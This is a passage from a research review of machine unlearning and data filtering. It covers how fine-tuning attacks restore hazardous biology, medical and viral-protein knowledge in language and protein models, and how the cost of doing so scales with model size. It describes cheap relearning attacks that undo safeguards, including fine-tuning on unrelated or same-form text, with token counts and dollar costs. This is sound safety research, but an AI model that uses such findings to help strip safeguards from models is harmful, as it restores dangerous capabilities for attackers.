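| **Gemma-3-4B-IT** (60.9) | | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 38.6 | 50.1 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 60.8 |
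| LOCUS | 39.0 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 | 55.2 |
| **Phi-4-mini-instruct** (58.6) | | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5 | 49.2 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| LOCUS | 39.8 | 41.2 | 43.9 | 48.6 | 53.8 |

After unlearning with gradient ascent, Qwen3-8B recovered 85% of its lost accuracy in 25 fine-tuning steps and practically all of it in 100. After LOCUS, it recovered 25% in 25 steps and 76% in 100. All three models needed about 50 steps after LOCUS to reach the accuracy they reached in 10 after gradient ascent. Casper and colleagues estimated that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, so the difference between 10 steps and 50 would hardly matter to an attacker.

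The true slowdown could be smaller, because Das and Roy used the same attack settings for every method instead of tuning them to each. Deeb and Roger's filtering suggests that WMDP questions overlap, so training on 100 of them may teach a model some of the answers to others. Das and Roy compared only unlearned models, without one that never had the knowledge, so we can't tell how much of LOCUS's rise from 37.8% to 58.4% is recovery and how much is new learning.

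Das and Roy also trained a simple classifier to read the correct answers from Qwen3-8B's activations. In the layers that LOCUS had changed, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 31.5%, compared with 67% to 68% for gradient ascent and the activation-based method. They take this as a sign that LOCUS erases the knowledge more deeply. But Łucki and colleagues had found something similar for RMU, where knowledge that was unreadable in the activations was still recoverable from the weights. When they converted the activations at each layer into answers, even the best layer scored only 31.8%, yet fine-tuning on five samples restored nearly all the knowledge.

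Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion about older methods in a broader study, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They classify unlearning by whether it spares the retain domain and whether brief fine-tuning reverses it, and they allow the attacker only as much data as the forget set contained. In one experiment, they had Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent with a constraint to protect other abilities reduced the model's accuracy on this material from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. Fine-tuning for one pass through the forget set brought it back to about 77%.

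Xu and colleagues also sent models up to 100 removal requests in a row. Under moderate settings, performance often collapsed in both the forget and the retain domain, then returned after fine-tuning. Under harsher settings, it did not return. Developers want lasting loss in the forget domain with everything else intact, and Xu and colleagues found only one case that seemed to qualify. "Lasting" here means that the loss survived a fixed amount of fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning might have reversed it.

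They found that forget-set text restored models fastest, and that retain-set and unrelated text also worked, but more slowly. Similarly, in the experiment described earlier, fine-tuning on school mathematics raised an RMU model's biology score. A model cannot learn biology from mathematics, so something other than the content of the training text must bring the knowledge back.

### The first explanation: the weights have not moved far enough

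Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and then had it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The pictures had to be unusual because a classifier recognises an ordinary aeroplane even if it never trained on that picture. A network retrained without the 500 pictures classified slightly under half of them correctly, so perfect unlearning should give the same score.

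Several unlearning methods got close to this figure. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned every network on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. The retrained network stayed just below 50%, but networks treated with some of the methods, including one that alters activations much as RMU does, rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The same happened when the 500 pictures came from all ten classes, and with a larger network and a second dataset.

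However, the attack made ten passes through the retain set, which is about 3% of the original training's 300 passes. That is a much larger share than in the longest attack on the models of O'Brien and colleagues, which used about 0.05% of the pretraining tokens. The classifier experiment shows that forgotten knowledge can return without any forgotten examples, but it is poor evidence about how much fine-tuning this takes in a language model.

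Siddiqui and colleagues explain the recovery by how little unlearning changes the weights. Write θ<sub>P</sub> for the weights before unlearning and θ<sub>U</sub> for the weights after it. Their first measure is the distance between the two, ‖θ<sub>U</sub> − θ<sub>P</sub>‖. The second comes from mixing the two networks in varying proportions:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_P+\lambda\,\theta_U,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

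If accuracy stays high for every value of λ, no ridge of high loss separates the two sets of weights. The networks that recovered most easily were close to the original. Siddiqui and colleagues found no such ridge between the original and networks unlearned with methods such as SCRUB, which pushes a network's predictions on the forget set away from the original's. They did find a clear ridge between the original and the retrained network.

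This suggests how training on unrelated data could revive old knowledge. The original weights fitted the retain set very well. If unlearning has moved the network only a short way along the same valley, more training on the retain set can move it back towards those weights and restore its knowledge of the forgotten pictures. Consistent with this explanation, recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures the network had never seen instead of the retain set. The original weights had not been fitted to these pictures, so training on them should pull the network back less strongly.

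The remedy is to move the weights further. Siddiqui and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

- adding random noise to all the weights and then repairing the network on the retain set
- rewarding distance from the original weights during unlearning
- raising the loss at the midpoint between the two networks, to create a ridge

The first two made the networks much more resistant to relearning than the earlier methods had. The third created a ridge but moved the weights less and gave less protection, so how far the weights move seems to predict resistance better than whether there is a ridge.

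The most resistant networks also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so some of their resistance may come from general damage. Moving the weights far from their original values also cannot guarantee resistance, because many weight changes barely affect what a network does. A method could make large changes of this kind without removing any knowledge.

### The second explanation: the new text has the same form as the old

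Hu and colleagues had suggested earlier that knowledge comes back through association. In a small experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the same lists, each cut off just after "Anthony". The model started to produce "Mark" again, although the name wasn't in the new training text. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps. When it had appeared three times, the model produced it in 23% of tests, and when it had appeared only once, the model never did.

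They then varied the relearning text:

| Relearning text | Tests in which the model produced the pair |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Later work by some of the same researchers concluded from experiments on WMDP and other benchmarks that relearning depends most on how closely the relearning text is related to the forgotten topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, pointing out that the more closely related sets of text were also larger. Each model had trained on its set once, so models given more closely related text had also trained for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared.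 On questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry.

Yoon and colleagues' own explanation is that the form of the text matters more than its subject. They tested this on a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They made the model unlearn ten of the authors, then checked whether it could still answer one type of question, which gives an author's place and date of birth and asks for the full name.

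They compared two kinds of relearning text. The first was about the same ten authors but asked different things, such as which genre an author was known for. The second asked for full names in the same words as the test questions, but about other authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, Yoon and colleagues used

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other and |*s*| is the length of a sentence. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one letter, so their similarity is 0.75. The same-topic text had an average similarity to the test questions of 0.23, and the same-form text had 0.45.

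The same-form text was consistently better at restoring the names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the same-topic text recovered none of them, while the same-form text restored names within a few steps. Yoon and colleagues also ran both attacks on a model trained on all the authors except the ten. That model produced none of the missing names at any point in 47 steps, so neither kind of text supplied the names.

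Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words unlearning suppresses. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" consists of a stock phrase and a name. Every answer uses much the same phrase, so the unlearning updates for all of them combine to suppress it. As unlearning continued, the loss rose more on the stock phrases than on the names. The model still held the names but could no longer produce the phrase that leads up to them. Training on other authors' names restores the phrase, which lets the model produce the forgotten names again.

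If that is right, a developer can prevent it by varying the wording. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget questions, which reduced their average similarity to the same-form text from 0.45 to 0.22. Unlearning then suppressed names and phrases about equally, and after 50 unlearning steps the same-form text no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an average score of 0.31 on the retained authors, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original wording. By contrast, Siddiqui and colleagues' networks lost some accuracy when distance in weight space made them more resistant.

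### Which evidence separates the two explanations?

If resistance to relearning depends on how far unlearning moved the weights, a model that was moved further should resist better whatever text the attacker uses, and paraphrasing should help only if it moves the weights further. If resistance depends on the form of the text, the same unlearned model should recover the knowledge with some forms of text but not others, and paraphrasing should protect even a model whose weights stay close to the original.

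After 50 steps of gradient ascent, attacks with same-form text succeeded and attacks with same-topic text did not. Both started from the same weights, so distance cannot explain the difference. Nor can form explain why Siddiqui and colleagues' unlearning methods differed, because they attacked every network with the same pictures, and some recovered almost completely while others barely did.

The two explanations may be compatible. Yoon and colleagues calculated the direction in which each kind of text would push the unlearned model's weights. The same-form text would push them in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten answers, while the direction for the same-topic text was much less similar. The form of the text could therefore determine whether an attack moves the weights back towards the original model, and distance could determine how far they have to move.

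Form alone does not account for all the results. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, women's names resembled the forgotten lists in form but brought back the pair in only 20% of tests. For WMDP, the texts that Yoon and colleagues reanalysed differed very little in form, so they offer only weak support for an explanation based on it. Their average similarity to the test questions was 0.22 for the most relevant set, 0.21 for the middle one and 0.18 for the filler text.

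Deeb and Roger's results also raise doubts about paraphrasing as a general remedy. Their forget sets already stated the same fact in several ways, for instance "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975" and "In 1975, Juan Carlos I assumed the role of King of Spain". Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions still recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. Those questions had the same format as the test, which may have helped the attack, but varying the wording during unlearning did not prevent it. The models had learned these facts in pretraining, whereas Yoon and colleagues' models learned about fictional authors in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuned facts can be easier to remove.

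A more decisive experiment would unlearn the same pretrained facts with uniform and with varied wording, stop each run at several distances from the original weights, and fine-tune every resulting model on both same-form and same-topic text. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the facts would show how much of any recovery was new learning.

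## Does relearning get cheaper or dearer as unlearned models grow?

Most researchers attack unlearned models of a single size, or a few models from different developers, so their results show little about the effect of size. In 2026, two groups ran the same attack on models of increasing size. Glarou and Jaggi reported the clearest figures. They needed about 170,000 tokens of fine-tuning to undo RMU in a model with 113 million parameters and about 150,000 in one with 1.03 billion. The number of tokens hardly changed, but it fell about tenfold as a share of pretraining, while the computation required rose about eightfold.

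### Filtering and RMU from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, covers a wider range of sizes. They pretrained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. Training was compute-optimal, so the smallest model was trained on about 1.2 billion tokens and the largest on about 36 billion. Models this small know too little about weapons to test, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy. Biology, the part of the retain domain closest to medicine, was most at risk.

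At each size, they trained one model on all the text and three on filtered text:

- Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical.
- Loss masking works on single tokens. The model still reads medical words, but training ignores its predictions of them.
- Token removal also ignores those predictions, and replaces the medical words with a placeholder.

Filtering by token is more precise than filtering by document because medical words are scattered across the web. Only about 23% of the pages had no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens in the pages the document filter dropped were not medical. To build the token classifier, Rathi and Radford examined Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features. They picked 600 features linked to medicine, labelled the tokens that activated them, and trained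 a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels.

Before any attack, filtering worked better on larger models. An unfiltered model could match the loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter document-filtered model on medical text with about 1/30 of the training computation. Matching a model of the same size trained with token removal took less than 1/7,000. In compute-optimal training, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million.

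The gap also appeared in conversation. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned every model on medical papers from PubMed until it matched the unfiltered model of the same size, choosing the fastest learning rate for each. For comparison, they ran the same attack on models treated with RMU. The computation needed to match the unfiltered model, as a share of pretraining computation, fell with size for every method, and it fell fastest for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the model with loss masking 3 times as many, and the model with token removal 13 times as many.

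A falling share does not mean that an attacker needs fewer tokens. Suppose the number of tokens needed for parity, *D*, follows a power law in the number of parameters, *N*:

$$D\propto N^{k}$$

Compute-optimal pretraining uses tokens in proportion to *N*, and the computation for each fine-tuning token is also proportional to *N*. It follows that

$$\text{pretraining share}\propto N^{k-1},\qquad \text{fine-tuning computation}\propto N^{k+1}$$

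If *k* were 0, as in the earlier invented example, every model would need the same number of tokens, and the share would fall 30-fold from the smallest to the largest model in this experiment. For any *k* between −1 and 1, the share falls and the computation rises as models grow. The falling curves therefore show only that *k* is below 1 for every method.

The choice of unit doesn't affect the comparison between methods. All models of one size have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining budget, so changing the unit multiplies the amount of retraining needed to relearn the knowledge by the same factor for every method. In this experiment, RMU became less resistant to relearning relative to filtering as models grew, whichever unit is used.

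Part of that decline may come from Rathi and Radford using the same RMU settings at every model size, including the length of the random target vector. Li and colleagues had needed a much longer target vector for a larger model, so the same settings may affect a large model less than a small one.

### One attack in three units

Glarou and Jaggi used the same corpus, proxy domain and type of attack at four model sizes, and published the token counts. Their document filter removes the fifth of the corpus that a classifier scores as most medical. In a test on labelled pages, it caught 99% of the medical ones, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. They also applied RMU to the filtered models, searching at each size for the most resistant settings within limits on the damage to other abilities. They compared these treatments with their own method, suppression during pretraining,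 after which relearning does get harder as models grow.

The table gives the millions of PubMed tokens that each model needed for parity, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Treatment | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token removal | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

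Only token removal became harder to undo as models grew. But it hid 20% of the tokens at the largest size and 15% at the smaller sizes, so the increase from 0.18 to 0.23 may come from the stricter filter.

The RMU row can be converted into the other units in the same way as in the earlier invented example.

| Cost of undoing RMU | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion | Change |
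|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 170,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 | 12% lower |
| Pretraining share | 0.0075% | 0.0038% | 0.0015% | 0.0007% | about 10 times lower |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ | about 8 times higher |

The largest model is by far the easiest to attack when relearning is measured as a share of pretraining, but the hardest when it is measured in computation. Neither trend would matter much to an attacker, because even the attack on the largest model would take only a little over two seconds on the chip in that example and cost a fifth of a cent. The amount of text needed is more likely to be a constraint, and it is nearly the same at every model size.

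The pretraining share also depends on how many tokens per parameter the model was pretrained on, which is unrelated to the attack. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80 instead of 20. If relearning still took the same number of tokens, that choice alone would make the share four times smaller.

Even the 12% fall in tokens may not be real. Each step of the attack processes 40,960 tokens, so undoing RMU took about four steps, and the decline from the smallest model to the largest is only half a step. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss after each step and pretrained each model only once. A power law through the two end points gives *k* ≈ −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero in an experiment this coarse.

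RMU used far more text than the attack that undid it. Glarou and Jaggi gave RMU the same number of medical tokens as their suppression method, which takes one step for every 50 steps of pretraining. If the batches were the same size, RMU processed about 45 million medical tokens at the smallest model size and 410 million at the largest, a ninefold increase. The attack did not take longer on the larger models.

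### Why the two experiments rank RMU differently

At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed fewer tokens to undo RMU than to undo document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens for RMU as for document filtering. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups applied RMU to different models. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models trained on data from which a filter had already removed most medical text. Rathi and Radford's main text and appendix don't name the model they applied it to, but they present RMU as an alternative to filtering, which implies that they started from the unfiltered model.

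A rough formula shows how this could reverse the ranking. Let *C*(*M*) be the number of tokens that a model *M* needs for parity and *u* the number needed to undo RMU. Then

$$C(M\text{ with RMU})\approx u+C(M)$$

For an unfiltered model, *C*(*M*) is zero because that model defines parity, so the attacker only has to undo RMU. For a filtered model, the attacker must undo RMU and then make up for the missing text, so the total must be higher than for filtering alone.

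The token counts in the first table fit this formula. At every model size, adding RMU to document filtering meant an attacker needed 40,000 to 50,000 more tokens, or about one more step of fine-tuning. RMU might therefore delay an attacker by only one step on an unfiltered model, compared with the two or three steps needed after filtering. Neither group tested this directly by attacking RMU on both filtered and unfiltered models.

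The optimiser does not explain the different rankings. Rathi and Radford trained and attacked their models with AdamW, a standard optimiser, while Glarou and Jaggi mostly used the newer Muon. But Glarou and Jaggi also repeated the experiment with AdamW at their two smallest sizes, and the attacker still needed more tokens to reach parity when RMU was added to filtering than with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, parity took 0.32 million tokens with RMU and 0.27 million without it. At 224 million parameters, it took 0.29 million and 0.19 million.

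The starting model does not explain everything, however. In Rathi and Radford's curves, RMU falls further behind filtering as models grow. If undoing RMU takes about the same number of tokens at every size, as it seems to in the first table, then larger document-filtered models should need more tokens than smaller ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, they needed slightly fewer. The two filters differ in strictness, but neither paper explains why that would reverse the trend. The fixed RMU settings could be part of the explanation if they made RMU weaker in larger models.

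### What the models had relearned at parity

The filtered models still lacked medical knowledge when they reached parity on PubMed text. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions, before the attack and when each model first reached parity on PubMed. The table shows how far this loss exceeded the unfiltered model's at 521 million parameters.

| Treatment | Before the attack | At parity on PubMed |
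|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token removal | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |

Fine-tuning made the model that had only been filtered slightly worse at medical questions. The attack on the RMU model undid most of RMU's additional effect, so the model performed about as it had after filtering alone. A loss 1.63 higher means the model typically gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability the unfiltered model gave it. The results at 113 million and 224 million parameters were similar.

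This supports the earlier suspicion that a model mostly learns how medical papers are written from 100,000 tokens. The nearly constant token count therefore measures how quickly fine-tuning undoes RMU and adapts a model to PubMed, not how quickly a filtered model learns medicine. That takes more text, and the amount could change differently with model size.

Rathi and Radford's loss may be a better measure of knowledge. They removed tokens unrelated to the subject from their evaluation texts, so general writing style counted for less. If RMU started from their unfiltered model, the medical knowledge was also still in the weights. Łucki and colleagues' five-sample attack on Zephyr-7B suggests that such knowledge can return along with the loss.

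### Other comparisons between sizes

Few researchers have measured relearning at several sizes within one established model family, such as Llama, Qwen or Pythia. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) tested it in Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using questions about fictional authors as the material to be forgotten.

BLADE makes a model uncertain about the forget data, but only up to a point. For each token *t*, the forget loss is

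$$\ell_t=\max\left(0,\ \tau\log V-H_t\right)$$

where *V* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and *H*<sub>t</sub> is the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over them. The highest possible entropy is log *V*. With τ set to 0.7, the loss reaches zero once the model is 70% as uncertain as it could be, and training stops changing the model on account of that token. Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three steps of ordinary training on the retain domain to repair any damage. It also adjusts how heavily it protects the retain domain, raising the weight quickly after damage and lowering it slowly afterwards.

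Toufikuzzaman and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on a combination of forgetting and general usefulness. BLADE scored about 0.80 at 1 billion parameters and 0.84 at 3 billion. After the models were fine-tuned for one pass through the forget data, the score fell by 69% on average, and by 61% for PDU, a rival method that also limits damage to the retain domain. The researchers suspect that BLADE changes the model just enough to remove visible traces of the forget data, without a margin of safety. That fits the earlier explanation that unlearning leaves the weights too close to where they started.

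These averages combine both model sizes and three sizes of forget set, so they cannot show whether the larger model relearned faster. The attack was also always a single pass through the data, which meant 40 questions for the smallest forget set and 400 for the largest. One pass with one random seed is weak evidence for a trend. Chen and colleagues found on the same benchmark that attacks are strongest when the attacker has the forgotten examples themselves, as the attacker did in the BLADE test, though their results depended heavily on the attack settings.

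Das and Roy's results allow a rough comparison between model families. After 25 steps of fine-tuning, Gemma-3-4B had regained 86% of the accuracy it had lost to gradient ascent, and Qwen3-8B, with twice as many parameters, had regained 85%. After LOCUS, the figures were 24% and 25%. The attack on both models trained only small matrices added to the weights. Their similar recovery after the same number of steps agrees with the nearly constant token counts for RMU. But Google and Alibaba trained these models on different data, which could hide an effect of size.

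There is somewhat more evidence about the effect of size in unlearned models that have not been attacked. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) fits power laws to the scores of models of several sizes, unlearned with its own method or with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. Larger models scored better on the knowledge they were meant to keep, while scores on the knowledge they were meant to forget rose and fell with no clear trend. These scores do not measure how much hidden knowledge an attacker could recover.

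### Why larger models might need fewer tokens

Larger models generally learn more from each token. Rathi and Radford use this to argue for strict filters, since a large enough model can learn useful subjects even from the little text that remains. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might acquire a dangerous ability from the few samples that get past a filter, or from examples in a user's prompt. In that case, filtering would become more effective as models grow, up to some point, and less effective beyond it. A model that can learn from so few samples should also learn quickly from an attacker's fine-tuning data.

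Glarou and Jaggi's two largest models offer a little support for the idea that larger models relearn in fewer tokens. RMU raised the PubMed loss to 3.28 above parity at 521 million parameters and 4.05 above it at 1.03 billion, yet the larger model reached parity in slightly fewer tokens. After document filtering alone, the gaps were about equal, at 0.23 and 0.21, and the larger model again needed fewer tokens. In both cases, though, the difference was less than one step. The RMU runs also used different weights for protecting the retain domain, 25 in the smaller model and only 1 in the larger.

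Another possibility is that unlearning hides more knowledge and removes less of it in larger models. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) tests whether models can still answer questions about people after unlearning, and whether they keep the same information in the form of biographies. With gradient ascent, the gap between the two widened as models grew, because larger models were better at suppressing the answers while preserving the biographies. An attacker would then have to restore only the model's ability to answer questions, which should take less text than teaching it the facts again. This prediction is a hypothesis, since the models were tested before any attempt at relearning.

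The same paper finds that facts which appear often in the pretraining data are harder to unlearn than rare ones at every model size. This complicates comparisons between compute-optimal models, because a model ten times as large is also trained on ten times as much text, in which common facts appear more often. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, only repeated pairs of names came back, which suggests that repetition also makes relearning easier. If larger models do relearn in fewer tokens, the cause could be repetition as well as size.

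The distinction matters for small models with long training runs. O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on as much text as a compute-optimal model with four times as many parameters. If repetition, rather than size, makes knowledge easy to restore, a small model trained for that long could be as easy to attack as a much larger one. Researchers could separate the two effects by training models of several sizes on the same text, then applying unlearning to each and attacking it.

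## Does leaving the knowledge out of pretraining change how the cost scales?

Unlearning methods such as RMU are easy to undo because much of the knowledge they are meant to remove is still in the weights. A model pretrained on filtered data never learned most of that knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it rather than uncover it. A filtered model is therefore the natural comparison for an unlearned model of the same size.

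The number of tokens an attacker needs to teach a filtered model may also change with the model's size. A larger filtered model has further to go before it reaches parity, but it also learns more from each token. The number of tokens needed will rise with size if the distance to parity grows faster than the amount learned per token, and fall if it grows more slowly.

### A 305-million-token attack

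O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 biology papers. A text search then checked every document for those terms, and about 92% contained too few to need further review. A small classifier could read the rest and decide which to discard. Because it had to read so few documents, the classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training a model.

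They compared an unfiltered model with two filtered versions. The stronger filter discarded every document that the search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more specialist text. The weaker filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier classified as harmless, so it removed only 5.0%. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

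Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right on the ordinary WMDP biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter tests. The first kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The second hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself. On the second test, the filtered models scored no better than chance before any attack.

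They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or two passes through the papers. As a post-hoc comparison, they used circuit breaking, which resembles RMU but turns the activations on forget-domain text at right angles to their original direction. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-hoc baselines. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if those models had little hidden knowledge to revive.

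O'Brien and colleagues also compared their attack with those in ten earlier papers on models of at least 1 billion parameters, and theirs used the most steps and the most distinct examples. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. However, a short attack may still be strong, because a researcher who has restored the knowledge in 50 steps has no reason to continue.

The 305 million tokens are the size of the longest attack, not a measurement of how much text it takes to reach parity. All the runs used the same learning rate, so a better-tuned attack might have recovered more knowledge with less text. The experiment also covers only one model size, so it can show that filtering is harder to undo than circuit breaking, but not how the difference changes with scale.

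Even this attack is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the attack's running time that one full run costs about $50. An attacker would probably find it harder to collect the relevant papers, about 150 million tokens of text, and learn how to fine-tune a model than to pay for the run.

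### When the attacker supplies the knowledge in the prompt

Filtering gives no protection if the attacker can paste the missing information into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract came with the question. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, because the method disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject, including text in the prompt. Combining the two safeguards covered more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract attached.

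This weakness may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. The model would add more if it could combine many passages into a plan or, as Rathi and Radford feared, pick up an ability from a few examples in the prompt. The attacker would then not have to fine-tune anything, so the relearning cost would no longer measure the protection that filtering provides.

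Besides leaving knowledge out, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the final training phase. The models seemed slightly slower to learn during an attack, but training on the false papers often raised their scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even incorrect papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

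### Recovery in protein models of five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues measured how the cost of undoing a filter changes across a much wider range of model sizes, but in protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings, and scientists use such models to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights. As a precaution, the developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2, two well-known biological models, left viral data out of pretraining.

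To find out how long the protection from filtering pretraining data lasts, Maiwald and colleagues pretrained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, which made up 0.9%.

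Before any attack, the filters worked better on larger models. With the narrower filter, the loss on viral proteins was 0.006 higher than the unfiltered model's at 8 million parameters and 0.173 higher at 3 billion. The loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size. Filtered and unfiltered models both improved on viral proteins with size, but the unfiltered ones improved more.

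Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They checked progress only every 500 steps, and less often for the largest model, so each cost is a range. The table shows the results for the widest filter, with models tested on proteins from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Token counts are the number of steps multiplied by about 262,000 tokens per step.

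| Parameters | ExaFLOPs to parity | Tokens to parity | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.13 billion | under 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

Recovery at 3 billion parameters costs between $47 and $79 if a chip rents for $4 an hour. That is trivial at these sizes, but Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

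The researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Larger models improved more after any given number of steps, but they also started further behind the unfiltered model, and this larger gap outweighed the faster learning.

The table clearly supports this explanation only up to 650 million parameters. Above that, the ranges overlap. The largest model performs 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter model, so if both needed the same number of tokens, attacking the largest would take 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is well within the measured range. The evidence for a further rise comes from another test, in which the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The 650-million-parameter model caught up after 500 to 1,000 steps, and the 3-billion-parameter model after 1,000 to 1,500.

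A model can also recover quickly from a wide starting gap. With the narrower filter, the loss at 650 million parameters rose by 0.36 on proteins from a group of human-infecting viruses, but only by 0.03 on the group in the table. Yet after the widest filter, a model of that size caught up on the human viruses by the first check, at 500 steps, while the group in the table took up to 4,000. Retroviruses dominate the human group and seem to be especially easy to learn. When Maiwald and colleagues left them out of both the fine-tuning data and the test, recovery on the remaining human viruses took up to 2,000 steps. The headline costs therefore overstate the fine-tuning needed to restore performance on the viruses that cause most concern.

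Useful abilities also recovered before loss did. At 3 billion parameters, the protein model's ability to predict the effects of mutations recovered after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, about a third of the computation needed for parity in loss. By contrast, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered medical models reached parity in loss on PubMed text without getting any better at medical questions. After fine-tuning on laboratory measurements from viral and other proteins, the recovered protein model also performed practically the same as the unfiltered one on viral proteins that neither had trained on.

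Two features of the attack limit what it shows about size. Maiwald and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, so part of the trend could reflect how well that rate suited each size. They also gave every model the same 435,000 or so withheld proteins. Each protein takes up at most 1,024 tokens, which puts the whole collection at no more than 445 million tokens. The 650-million-parameter model must have gone through it at least twice to reach parity. A larger model may need more training without needing more proteins. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so a shortage of data would not stop an attacker.

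### Why the pretraining share rises in one experiment and falls in another

In the protein models, the share of pretraining needed to undo a filter grew with model size, but Rathi and Radford found that it shrank in language models. Maiwald and colleagues note the conflict and mention that all their models had the same pretraining budget. That difference in design may be enough to explain the conflicting results.

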